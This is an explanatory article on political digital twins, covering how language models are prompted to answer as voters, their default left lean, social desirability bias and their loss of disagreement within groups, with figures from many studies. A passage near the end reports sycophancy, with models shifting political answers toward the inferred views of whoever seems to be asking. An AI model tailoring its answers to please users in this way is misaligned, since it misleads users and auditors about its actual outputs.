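# Bias in political opinions generated by language models, and the limits of political digital twins

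## How a language model is asked to answer as a voter

A political digital twin is a language model that receives data about a real person or group and predicts how they would answer political questions. Most are the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Social scientists began using them to imitate opinion surveys in the early 2020s, and polling firms, political campaigns and governments have since become interested, largely because simulated answers are quick and cheap. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) generated 60,360 completed 27-question questionnaires in about 50 hours for roughly $300. They were imitating the Singapore part of the World Values Survey, which reached 2,012 people, mostly through interviews at home.

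### From next-word prediction to a survey answer

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next in a text, given the text so far. During training, software compares the model's probabilities at each point in an enormous body of writing with the token that came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that token more probable. GPT-3, which the company OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from more than 45 terabytes of text. After the words "Can you come", such a model gives "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one, but if "come" is changed to "eat", "bananas" becomes more probable than "home". To write, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

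A model asked to answer as a voter draws on whatever its training text contains about farmers, Catholics or Republicans, from news reports to forum arguments. The procedure never measures what share of a population holds an opinion. Madden (2025) illustrates this in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* with the example of a 30-year-old Midwestern farmer. A model told to answer as this man imitates what such a person might say, based on traces in its training text, rather than picking a farmer at random from the Midwest. The imitation may still be good, especially on subjects that people have written about at length.

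After this first stage, a model mostly just continues text. If it is given a question, it may well produce three more, as if completing a questionnaire. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model to follow instructions, using examples of good answers and ratings of its own answers by people or other models. The original GPT-3 had no post-training, but the chatbots that most people use today all do. Madden describes post-training as "behavioral alignment and not statistical correction". Raters reward answers that are useful or polite, and nobody checks whether a thousand answers taken together have the same spread as the opinions of a thousand citizens. Because post-training could even make the spread worse, *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of six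 open models with and without it.

A persona prompt turns this machinery into a survey respondent by placing a description of a person before a question. Here is a short invented one:

> I am a 58-year-old white woman. I live in Ohio and go to church most weeks. I am conservative and consider myself a Republican. In 2016, I voted for

The text stops there, and the model continues it. Suppose the model gives "Trump" a probability of 0.80, "Clinton" 0.15, and other words the rest. The researcher can have the software draw an answer at random according to these probabilities, or record the more probable candidate. Either way, the researcher would most likely record a vote for Trump. The format comes from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method.

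Prompts for post-trained chatbots are worded somewhat differently. In its *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, the polling firm Verasight gives the model a paragraph listing age, sex, race, education, income and place of residence, along with standing instructions to stand in for a human respondent and to choose one of the listed responses word for word. A model playing the woman from Ohio would then get an ordinary question ("Do you approve or disapprove of the president's performance?") and return a single word, such as "Approve". Most researchers ask one or a few questions at a time and reset the model in between, so that earlier answers cannot affect later ones. Of 75 preprints that Lam and colleagues reviewed, 66 used this approach. Naive prompting means giving a general-purpose model only a persona and a question, without training it on survey data or correcting its answers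 against such data.

### Simulating a group and simulating a person

Repeat the exercise with many different profiles and the answers form a silicon sample, a set of simulated responses that takes the place of a survey sample. Argyle and colleagues coined the term, and they had a particular problem in mind. The people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the electorate, so a model's unprompted answers will reflect the wrong mix of people. Their remedy was to take the mix from elsewhere. Write V for a vote and B for a background (the traits in the profile). The overall probability of a vote is then

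P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. The model supplies only the first term, the probability of a vote given a background. The second, how common each background is, comes from a survey with a representative sample. This corrects the mix of people. It does nothing about errors in the first term: if the model has the wrong idea of how churchgoing women in Ohio vote, having the right number of them in the sample will not help.

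A silicon sample can use the profiles of real respondents without trying to reproduce any of them, while a simulation of a named individual tries to reproduce that person, usually with much more data about them. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab whom Karpas (2026) interviewed for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, calls the first kind "synthetic populations" and reserves "digital twin" for the second. Others, such as the Collective Intelligence Project, which is developing a test for these systems, use "digital twin" more loosely and apply it to simulated groups. The right answer for a group is a distribution, say 60% in favour and 40% against, while the right answer for a named person is a single response that the person can confirm or deny.

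### Argyle and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3

Argyle and colleagues set out to show that GPT-3 contained many biases rather than one, and that giving it a group member's profile could elicit that group's bias. They defined "algorithmic fidelity" as how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those within human subpopulations. They proposed four criteria for it, deliberately without numerical thresholds: readers should be unable to tell the model's responses from human ones, readers should be able to infer the respondent's background from the responses, the responses should follow naturally from the profile, and the links between attitudes, traits and behaviour should match those in human data.

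Their best-known test used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running series of academic surveys of US voters. For each participant in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 surveys, they wrote a first-person profile from up to ten facts, including race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They recorded how likely GPT-3 was to complete a sentence about that year's vote with the Republican or the Democratic candidate, and counted a Republican probability above one half as a Republican vote.

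| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Gap in points | Individual votes matched | Matched among pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 1.3 | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 4.5 | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 6.0 | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it did not include the 2020 results, which makes the 89% score more impressive. But the profiles included party identification, which predicts most votes in US presidential elections even without details such as church attendance. GPT-3 matched 97% of strong partisans in every year. Among independents who leaned to neither party, for whom predictions had to rely on the other facts in the profile, its 2020 score was barely better than chance.

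Two further experiments covered more than votes. In one, GPT-3 and human respondents each listed four words describing Republicans and Democrats, and 2,873 people then judged the lists without knowing their source. They judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to be written by humans. In the other, the researchers gave GPT-3 a participant's answers to eleven ANES questions and had it predict the twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from that in the human data by 0.026 on average.

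Argyle and colleagues concluded that, in US politics, researchers could use a silicon sample to explore hypotheses, try out question wordings and plan an analysis before paying for human respondents (the word-list experiment had cost $29). They cautioned that fidelity at the group level "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual", and that researchers would have to establish fidelity again for each new subject.

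With GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, Lam and colleagues reproduced the average opinions of Singaporeans moderately well. But the simulated answers varied too little, and the correlations between opinions bore little resemblance to those in human answers.

### Four targets

People want at least four different things from simulated voters. In rising order of difficulty, they are:

- **The topline**, or the result for the whole population: what share of adults approve of the president?
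- **A subgroup's opinion**: what share of Hispanic men under 30 approve?
- **One person's answer**: does this particular man approve?
- **The effect of a policy or message**: how many people would change their minds if the president cut fuel taxes, or if they saw a certain advertisement?

Prediction gets harder as mistakes have less chance to cancel out. In a poll's overall result, a Democrat whom the model wrongly counts as a Republican is offset by a Republican wrongly counted as a Democrat anywhere in the country. In a subgroup's result, the two mistakes cancel only if both voters belong to that subgroup. When the model predicts one person's answer, there is no second mistake to offset the first. The effect of a message is the difference between a voter's answers with and without it, and a real voter can give only one of those answers at a given moment.

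A simulated poll can come close to the real result overall and still be far off within subgroups. In an early test, Verasight wrote personas for 1,500 of its own human respondents and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, predict their answers. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that the simulated approval rating for Donald Trump was off by about four points overall, while errors within subgroups reached 30 points.

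Twins that predict most people's votes correctly can still get a group's vote share wrong, though perfect twins could not. If a model gets 85 of 100 votes right, its vote share can be off by anything from about zero to 15 points, depending on how far the 15 mistakes cancel out. The mistakes can also be concentrated in one group. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, repeated the ANES exercise for the same three elections with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. Individual accuracy stayed near 85%, yet the gap between a group's simulated and reported vote shares reached ten points or more. The table of GPT-3's results above shows a milder case, in which the match with individuals improved at each election from 2012 to 2020 while the overall vote share became less accurate.

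Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three current models predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans from six facts about each person. They scored individual agreement on a measure that penalises large misses more than small ones, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. On whether vaccines are safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.32, about the same as the 0.34 scored by a conventional statistical model using the same six facts. But Claude predicted that 34% of the people would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did. Its predictions ranked people by scepticism fairly well but greatly overestimated the number of sceptics. Rewriting the prompt as a formal survey record raised Claude's agreement with individuals on a second question, about federal oversight of vaccine safety, but made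 the overall distribution of its predictions less accurate.

Effects are the hardest target to predict, because accuracy about existing opinions comes mostly from differences between people, while an effect is a change within them. Suppose that an advertisement would change the votes of 3 voters in 100. Twins that matched every vote beforehand and did not respond to the advertisement would still match 97 votes in 100 afterwards, but they would put the effect at zero. A model can also be wrong about opinions and right about an effect. If it overstates Democratic support by ten points both with and without the advertisement, the error cancels in the subtraction. Madden cites work by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across many social science experiments. Accuracy on one of the four targets does not guarantee accuracy on another, so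 each needs its own test against human data. *Experimental and Observational Inferences from LLMs* describes a research interest that began with individual and aggregate psychology and now extends to causal questions.

### Who builds and uses simulated voters

The main product for campaigns is the synthetic focus group, in which simulated voters react to a slogan or a position. Campaigns using it need the fourth target, even when sellers promote it by citing accuracy on the first. Karpas reports that Novelli advises parties not to use these groups to learn how people make sense of politics, and to use them for choosing between messages only when a mistake would do little harm and could be reversed. People in the trade disagree about synthetic respondents. Greenwood (2026) wrote in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, published in the magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, that they may yield some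 useful predictions but remain fundamentally different from human beings.

Pollsters and political scientists mostly want a poll's overall result, and the US midterm elections of November 2026 let them test whether language models could predict it when no model could have read the results. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) examines whether silicon samples can mimic respondents in pre-election polls. Verasight ran 1,000 personas per state through OpenAI's GPT-6 for 14 Senate races and froze the forecasts five weeks before the vote. According to the firm's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the forecasts typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, against 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The forecasts picked 9 of the 14 winners, and the polls picked 10. Verasight sells surveys of real people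 and so has an interest in this result, though the synthetic method it tested was also its own.

Government use is harder to establish. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes public institutions that use AI to predict how rural voters might react to a climate law, or how a neighbourhood might react to a zoning change, but it names no agency that does so. Start-ups such as Aaru and Simile sell simulations of people, and Simile grew out of research on twins built from long interviews. Some proposals go further and would let twins vote on citizens' behalf. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a chapter on this idea, uses twins that consist of a short list of demographic traits and some choices between pairs of policies, and describes them as far from the state of the art.

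## The model's own political lean and how it enters simulated answers

If someone asks a chatbot whether the country should admit more refugees, without giving it a persona, the answer is the model's default opinion. "Opinion" here means a pattern in the model's answers. If a persona prompt comes before the question, the answer is a simulated opinion, which is supposed to match the person described. A lean in default opinions may carry over into simulated ones, but it does not have to, just as an actor with strong left-wing views can play a conservative convincingly. Having no political views is not enough to play the part well, because an actor who has never listened to conservatives will still play one badly.

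In *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models*, Qi, Lyu and Luo (2024) simulated voters with GPT-3.5, a model behind the early ChatGPT. Other researchers had already placed the model on the libertarian left, but when given profiles that included party and ideology, it matched the 2020 votes of 96% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans. On the political opinions of Chinese citizens, its answers were close to random guesses. The researchers blame training text that is mostly in English and developers who are mostly Western, which a politically neutral default would not have fixed.

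Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, measured how much personas affect the accuracy of simulated answers. They put ten ANES questions to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and scored the distance between its answers and those of real respondents from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.265 without personas and 0.090 when the model was given eight facts about each simulated person, a reduction of about two thirds.

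### Where a lean comes from

Models learn from what people write, and some people write far more than others. The best-known study of whose views models reflect is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), though the models it tested are now outdated. It compared the default answers of nine models with those of 60 groups of Americans, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The score falls the further a model's answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the group's. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away out of a possible three and scores 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

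The models without post-training came closest to people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to liberals and to people with high incomes and good educations. The scores of two OpenAI models show the change:

| Group | davinci (no post-training) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
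| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

After post-training, the gap between the model's scores for liberals and the very conservative grew from almost nothing to 0.06, but its score fell for every group, including liberals. The post-trained model usually put more than 99% of the probability on a single option, and no real group is that unanimous. Its lean also varied by subject, and on religion it came closest to conservatives.

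The raters are one likely cause of the shift. The groups that OpenAI's post-trained models matched best resemble the raters OpenAI hired for an earlier model, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues were cautious about this explanation because OpenAI has not published who rated its commercial models. A post-trained model from another company, AI21 Labs, stayed close to the models without post-training, so post-training does not always cause the shift.

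Another cause is the models' tendency to give socially acceptable answers. Human respondents do this too, and survey researchers call it social desirability bias. Developers sensibly train models not to express prejudice, but Chapala and colleagues suspect that this training also affects simulations, so that a model gives a socially acceptable answer even for a persona who would oppose taking in refugees in real life.

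Developers also shape political answers on purpose. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic does this with its model, Claude. During post-training, Anthropic rewards answers that fit certain written traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to identify the model as conservative or liberal. It also gives Claude instructions on political balance at the start of every conversation in its app. A model's default opinions therefore depend partly on its developer's choices, and they can change with the next version.

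### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Most current models still lean left when researchers make them take positions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in multi-turn role-play scenarios and scored their answers from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, averaged about −8, which was not distinguishable from the centre on this test. In August 2026 the *Washington Post* tested leading models on contentious questions and found that they consistently favoured left-leaning arguments, according to the Houston radio station KTRH's *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026).

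Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, reports the most lopsided results, from a test before the 2026 midterm elections. Researchers at the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%. Local politics made only a modest difference. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, still chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

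Political bias appears much milder in the laboratories' own measurements, mainly because they measure something different. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 then graded the answers for faults such as stating political views as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, on a scale where 1 is very biased, and scores about 30% lower for GPT-5. Emotionally charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

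Anthropic tested whether models put equal effort into opposing political requests, using 1,350 pairs such as an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and one defending the Republicans'. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A Claude model graded the responses, and Claude was given its instructions on political balance while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, so the small differences near the top mean little.

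A model that treats users equally may still lean to one side when it answers a survey. Grok 4 was among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's test, but a later Grok model picked Republicans nine times out of ten. Tests that make a model choose an answer are more relevant to simulated surveys.

### Are forced-choice results stable?

Critics object that multiple-choice tests force models to state positions they would never state in ordinary use. OpenAI makes this objection to the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that places people on left–right and authoritarian–libertarian axes. It also told TechCrunch that the Convovo test, which used an interface for software developers, does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

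For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the midterms. Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

Models also appear less partisan in writing tasks. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write essays, posts and similar texts on 107 proposals from Swedish voter guides, producing 148,302 responses. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The models' positions depended on the issue and the task, and Grok differed most from the rest on migration, crime and gender.

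A model's lean also changes with who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models three standard political questionnaires and varied only the stated identity of the person asking. From 30,990 responses, they concluded that such tests partly measure sycophancy, the tendency of models to adapt answers to the user's views. This applies even when no identity is stated, because the questionnaire itself implies a certain kind of person is asking. The Princeton-based Algorithms+Elections Project found a small effect of this kind in daily use. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

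For political twins, the instability of the measured lean matters more than the objection that nobody talks to a chatbot in multiple-choice questions. If the lean depends on wording and on who seems to be asking, a pollster cannot use a score from one questionnaire to work out how far to adjust the results of another. The multiple-choice objection has little force here because silicon samples consist of such questions.

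*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that models given a centrist persona answered almost as they did with no persona, although their answers to individual propositions put them on the libertarian left. If that holds generally, the moderates in a silicon sample would have the model's lean even where the partisans do not, and the lean could escape notice. Moderates and independents are also the voters whose views are hardest to predict from the other facts in a profile.

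### From a leaning model to a leaning electorate

The usual argument for expecting a left-wing bias in simulated voters has three premises:

1. Without a persona, the model answers to the left of the public.
2. A persona moves the answer only part of the way from the default to the real view of the person described.
3. The pull that remains is to the left for most personas and questions, so it does not cancel out when the answers are added up.

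If a model leans left by default and that default enters its simulated answers, the simulated electorate will be to the left of the real one. Suppose, for simplicity, that every simulated answer is a mixture of 80% persona and 20% default, and that the default is 90% Democratic. A group that votes 30% Democratic will then come out at 42% (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90), while a group that votes 90% Democratic will still come out at 90%. If models worked like this, a pollster could estimate the mixture once and correct for it.

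The first premise is true of most models but not all, and Grok is an exception. The main support for the second comes from Santurkar and colleagues, who also asked their models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. Most models moved closer to each group, but by similar amounts, so the groups they had matched worst by default remained the worst matched. GPT-3.5's 90% success with Republican voters is evidence against the second premise. A model's default lean probably affects its answers most when the persona says little that bears on the question, and it has little effect on a question about votes when the persona states a party.

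Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, simulated US elections and varied how much of each persona a language model wrote. They started with 1,000 personas per state, described only by age, sex, race and state in proportions taken from census data. Language models then added details in stages: first income, education and occupation, chosen from fixed lists; then party, leisure habits and other subjective traits, in the models' own words; and finally a free-form description of the whole person. When Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, generated both the personas and their votes, the census-only personas came closest to the real 2024 result. Each added stage of detail shifted the simulated vote to the left, until the Democrats won every state. The same shift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the model's training text presumably included those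 results.

A model's political lean can enter a simulated poll through the people it invents, as well as through the answers it gives for them. A silicon sample, meaning a set of simulated survey respondents, is meant to take its mix of people from outside the model. When the model invents people's party and outlook, it supplies that mix itself. If it makes too many of them progressive, the result will be a Democratic landslide even if it simulates every vote perfectly. Li and colleagues found that longer persona descriptions were more cheerful, with many words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and little about hardship. Personas with longer descriptions were also more likely to prefer an expensive green car to a cheaper ordinary one. The leftward drift appeared across most combinations of persona-writing and answering models, but Yi-34B leaned strongly to the right.

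Taking traits from survey or census data instead of letting the model invent them removes one source of error, but simulations can still produce Democratic landslides. In *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024) built personas statistically from census and commercial data, then simulated the 2024 presidential election with models trained on earlier text. They compared the models in 11 competitive states. Given only people's backgrounds, GPT-4o put the Republican share 21.35 points too low on average. Its average absolute error was also 21.35 points, so it erred towards the Democrats in every state. Llama 3.1 70B was almost 20 points too low.

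Adding the parties' platforms and the candidates' biographies to the prompt made GPT-4o's error larger and Llama's smaller. The researchers then had the model judge how liberal or conservative the person was and use that judgement to predict the vote. GPT-4o's error fell to 2.95 points and Llama's to 5.44, both still towards the Democrats. With the same two-step prompt, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was off by 14.57 points. GPT-4o's error was 21 points with one prompt and about 3 with another, so the model's lean alone cannot explain the difference.

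### Electorates that come out too Republican

Yu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on the profiles of real ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020, and the results do not fit the simple explanation. The table gives the error in the Republican share of the two-party vote, in percentage points. A plus sign means the simulated electorate was too Republican.

| What GPT-4o received | 2016, ANES | 2020, ANES | 2024, competitive states |
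|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | +15.6 | −11.1 | −21.4 |
| Background, platforms and biographies | +18.7 | −31.2 | −26.0 |
| The same, plus the person's reported or inferred ideology | −0.9 | +5.6 | −3.0 |

(The paper's text describes the low 2020 figures as Democratic support, but its formula defines them as Republican shares, and the table follows the formula.)

When prompted only with respondents' backgrounds, GPT-4o predicted that 63% had voted Republican in 2016, but only 48% had. For 2020, the same model and type of prompt underestimated the Republican vote. The 2020 profiles lacked some of the traits available for 2016, which may explain part of the change, but a fixed leftward bias cannot explain the 2016 overestimate.

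Other simulated electorates have also come out too Republican: GPT-3's in 2020, Llama-3.1-8B's in 2012 and 2016, and GPT-6's in the 2026 Senate races.

The third premise therefore fails. A persona introduces its own errors, because the model's representation of how such people vote may be exaggerated or outdated, and these errors can outweigh the default lean. Nobody has yet separated the two sources of error well enough to predict which will have the larger effect in a new election.

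This rules out a single fixed correction. If a pollster had measured GPT-4o's background-only error for the 2016 election and subtracted those 15.6 points from its 2020 forecast, the simulated Republican share would have dropped from 30.1% to 14.6%. The true figure was 41.2%, so the error would have grown from 11 points to 27. A correction has to be based on human answers to a similar question, for the model and prompt in use, and the developer's next update may invalidate it.

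### Prompts against social desirability bias

A better prompt might prevent some of the bias. Chapala and colleagues tested this on the bias towards socially acceptable answers, using the ten ANES questions and three models (GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1). For each question with a socially approved side, they calculated a desirability gap, which is positive when the simulated respondents favour that side more than the real ones do. On a question with a single approved option, a gap of 0.20 means that the share of simulated respondents who chose it was 20 percentage points higher than the share of real ones. The average gap over nine questions ranged from 0.12 to 0.22 across the three models.

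The approved side was also the more left-wing side on all nine questions, so a positive gap could simply reflect political lean. Results on individual questions suggest that lean is not the only cause. GPT-4.1-mini had a gap of 0.30 on drug addiction, where left and right differ little, and only 0.05 on gun regulation, where they differ a lot. The gap was 0.43 on race diversity, where both approval and political lean could explain it.

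The researchers tried four changes, most of them borrowed from methods that reduce the bias in human respondents:

- **Third-person wording**: ask how "this respondent" would answer instead of asking "you", with more neutral language in some questions.
- **Reversed questions**: ask, for example, whether climate change is unrelated to severe weather.
- **An appeal to logic**: tell the model that it values objectivity and rational analysis.
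- **An appeal to sincerity**: promise that nobody will judge the answers and ask for honesty.

Only the third-person wording helped with any regularity. It reduced the average size of the gap from 0.20 to 0.15 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.31 to 0.25 for the smaller Llama, but increased it for the larger Llama. That model already tended towards extreme answers, and it chose "favour" on gay marriage less often than real respondents did, so there was no excess of approved answers to remove. Reversing the questions made the results worse on average, partly because it changed the meaning of some questions. The appeals to logic and sincerity both widened GPT-4.1-mini's gap. Chapala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that appealing to sincerity makes the exchange look more like an evaluation and so leads to safer answers.

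Because there were only nine questions, most of the average effects could be due to which questions the researchers chose. The most dependable result came from changing only "you" to "this respondent", which reduced the gap by about a fifth for both GPT-4.1-mini and the smaller Llama. With GPT-4.1-mini, the full rewording helped and failed on largely the same questions in the 2024 ANES as in 2020. It was also tested on ten World Values Survey questions in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain. It brought answers closer to human ones and reduced an excess of approved answers in all three countries on only two of those questions, which asked whether the environment should come before the economy and whether a strong leader is a good way to run a country.

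## Why simulated voters of one kind agree too much

A simulated electorate can get the average opinion right and still be wrong about how much people disagree. Language models tend to lose variety within a group, which is the disagreement among people who share a description, such as churchgoing Republican women over 60. In doing so, they often exaggerate the differences between groups, such as the gap between the average answer of those women and that of young Democratic men.

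### Splitting disagreement into two parts

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. If Y is an answer and X is the profile of the person giving it, the law of total variance splits the spread in two:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

The first term is the average disagreement among people with the same profile. The second is how much the average answer varies between profiles. A model that always returns the most likely answer for a profile gives everyone with that profile the same answer, so the first term is zero.

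Suppose that 65% of one group and 35% of another group of equal size support a policy, and that a model gives each person the more common answer in their group. Support counts as 1 and opposition as 0.

| | Real people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Support in group A | 65% | 100% |
| Support in group B | 35% | 0% |
| Topline | 50% | 50% |
| Gap between groups | 30 points | 100 points |
| Variance within groups | 0.2275 | 0 |
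| Variance between groups | 0.0225 | 0.25 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Among real people, 91% of the variance is within the groups. The model removes all of it and more than triples the gap between the groups. A researcher who checked only the topline and the total variance would miss this, because both are exactly right. The topline is right only because the groups are symmetrical around 50%. If they supported the policy at 65% and 55%, the model would return 100% for both, which would move the topline from 60% to 100% and erase the real 10-point gap.

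### Why the likeliest answer is tempting

Li, Li and Qiu (2025) prove in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* that a model predicts a group's opinions most accurately by always giving the group's most common answer. Let p₁ be the share of the group that holds the most common opinion, p₂ the share that holds the next most common, and so on, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the probabilities that the model gives each answer. The chance of matching a random member is the sum of pᵢqᵢ. No pᵢ exceeds p₁ and the q's add up to 1, so the sum can't exceed p₁, and it equals p₁ when the model always gives the most common answer. In group A above, always answering "support" matches 65% of people. A model that answered "support" 65% of the time, as the group does, would match only 54.5% (0.65² + 0.35²).

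Li, Li and Qiu suggest that training pushes models towards this strategy. That does not fit the first stage of training, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. On average, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real proportions. With a 65/35 split, a model that assigned 65% to the more common answer would have an average penalty of 0.65, and one that assigned 99% would have 1.62. The proof fits post-training better, since raters judge whole answers, and it fits researchers' own choices best. Argyle and colleagues counted any Republican probability above one half as a Republican vote. In its first prompt, Verasight told the model to return the response it thought "most likely", which excludes less common answers.

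To measure how much variation is lost, Li, Li and Qiu gave 395 profiles combining sex, race, education and religion to GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1, and asked about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. They used the models' probabilities for each option, so random sampling did not affect the results. On abortion, one option received more than 95% of the answers in 80% of GPT-4's groups, compared with 40% of the groups in the 2020 ANES survey. On immigration, the share of groups with this level of agreement was nearly 100% for GPT-4 and the two larger Llamas, compared with 30% in the survey. The real difference is probably larger, because the survey averaged only about 16 people per profile, and a group of one or two people can easily be unanimous by chance.

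On abortion, GPT-4's answers were expected to match individuals' real answers 49% of the time. Answers drawn at random from real people with the same profile would have matched 44% of the time. A pollster who chose between the two methods on individual accuracy would pick GPT-4 and lose most of the disagreement among people with the same profile.

### ChatGPT and the feeling thermometers

The best-known early demonstration, by Bisbee and colleagues (2024), used ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, which is now long outdated. They took the profiles of 7,530 people from the 2016 and 2020 ANES, including age, race, income, party, ideology and interest in politics. For each profile, they generated 30 simulated respondents, who rated 16 groups, such as Muslims, conservatives and the Democratic Party, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), for a total of 3,614,400 ratings.

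Each overall simulated average fell within a standard deviation of the human average (a loose standard on this scale), and the groups were in largely the right order of popularity. But the simulated ratings varied too little, especially those of racial and religious groups. When the researchers divided respondents by party and race, the averages were often 10 to 20 degrees off, and simulated partisans were more hostile to the other side than real ones.

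If simulated answers vary too little, a researcher who uses them to plan a study will recruit too few people to reliably detect an effect. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a survey would need to detect a change since 2012 in the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one. In the simulated data, the standard deviation was 16.1 and the gap changed by 12.5 degrees, so 33 people would be enough for a 99% chance of detection. In the human data, the standard deviation was 31.4 and the change was 7.8 degrees, so the survey would need almost ten times as many people.

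They also ran 22 regressions, which estimate how each trait relates to a rating when the other traits are held constant. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. A political scientist using the simulated data could therefore have concluded that a trait is associated with warmer feelings when it is associated with colder ones among the human respondents.

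Finally, the researchers ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings closely resembled April's. OpenAI then updated the model, and in July the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler. The researchers had changed nothing themselves and could not find out what the update involved.

### What newer models do

The problem persists in models from 2025 and 2026. GPT-5.4's simulated Singaporeans, described earlier, varied too little, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) has since measured both terms of the variance for two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Each model received profiles of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. A profile listed 31 facts: the person's country, nine circumstances such as age and income, and 21 personal values. The models then answered 15 questions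 on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion, and a regression estimated how much of the variance followed from the profile. In the table, 1 is the total variance of the human answers.

| | Predictable from the profile | Not predictable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Gemini's total variance is not far below the human total, but it is made up very differently. Most human disagreement is between people who share the same 31 facts, and the models reproduce less than a third of it. On whether children should learn obedience, differences between profiles alone produced more variance in both models' answers than real respondents showed in total. Too little variety is therefore only part of the problem, since simulated answers can vary widely and still follow the profile far too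 closely.

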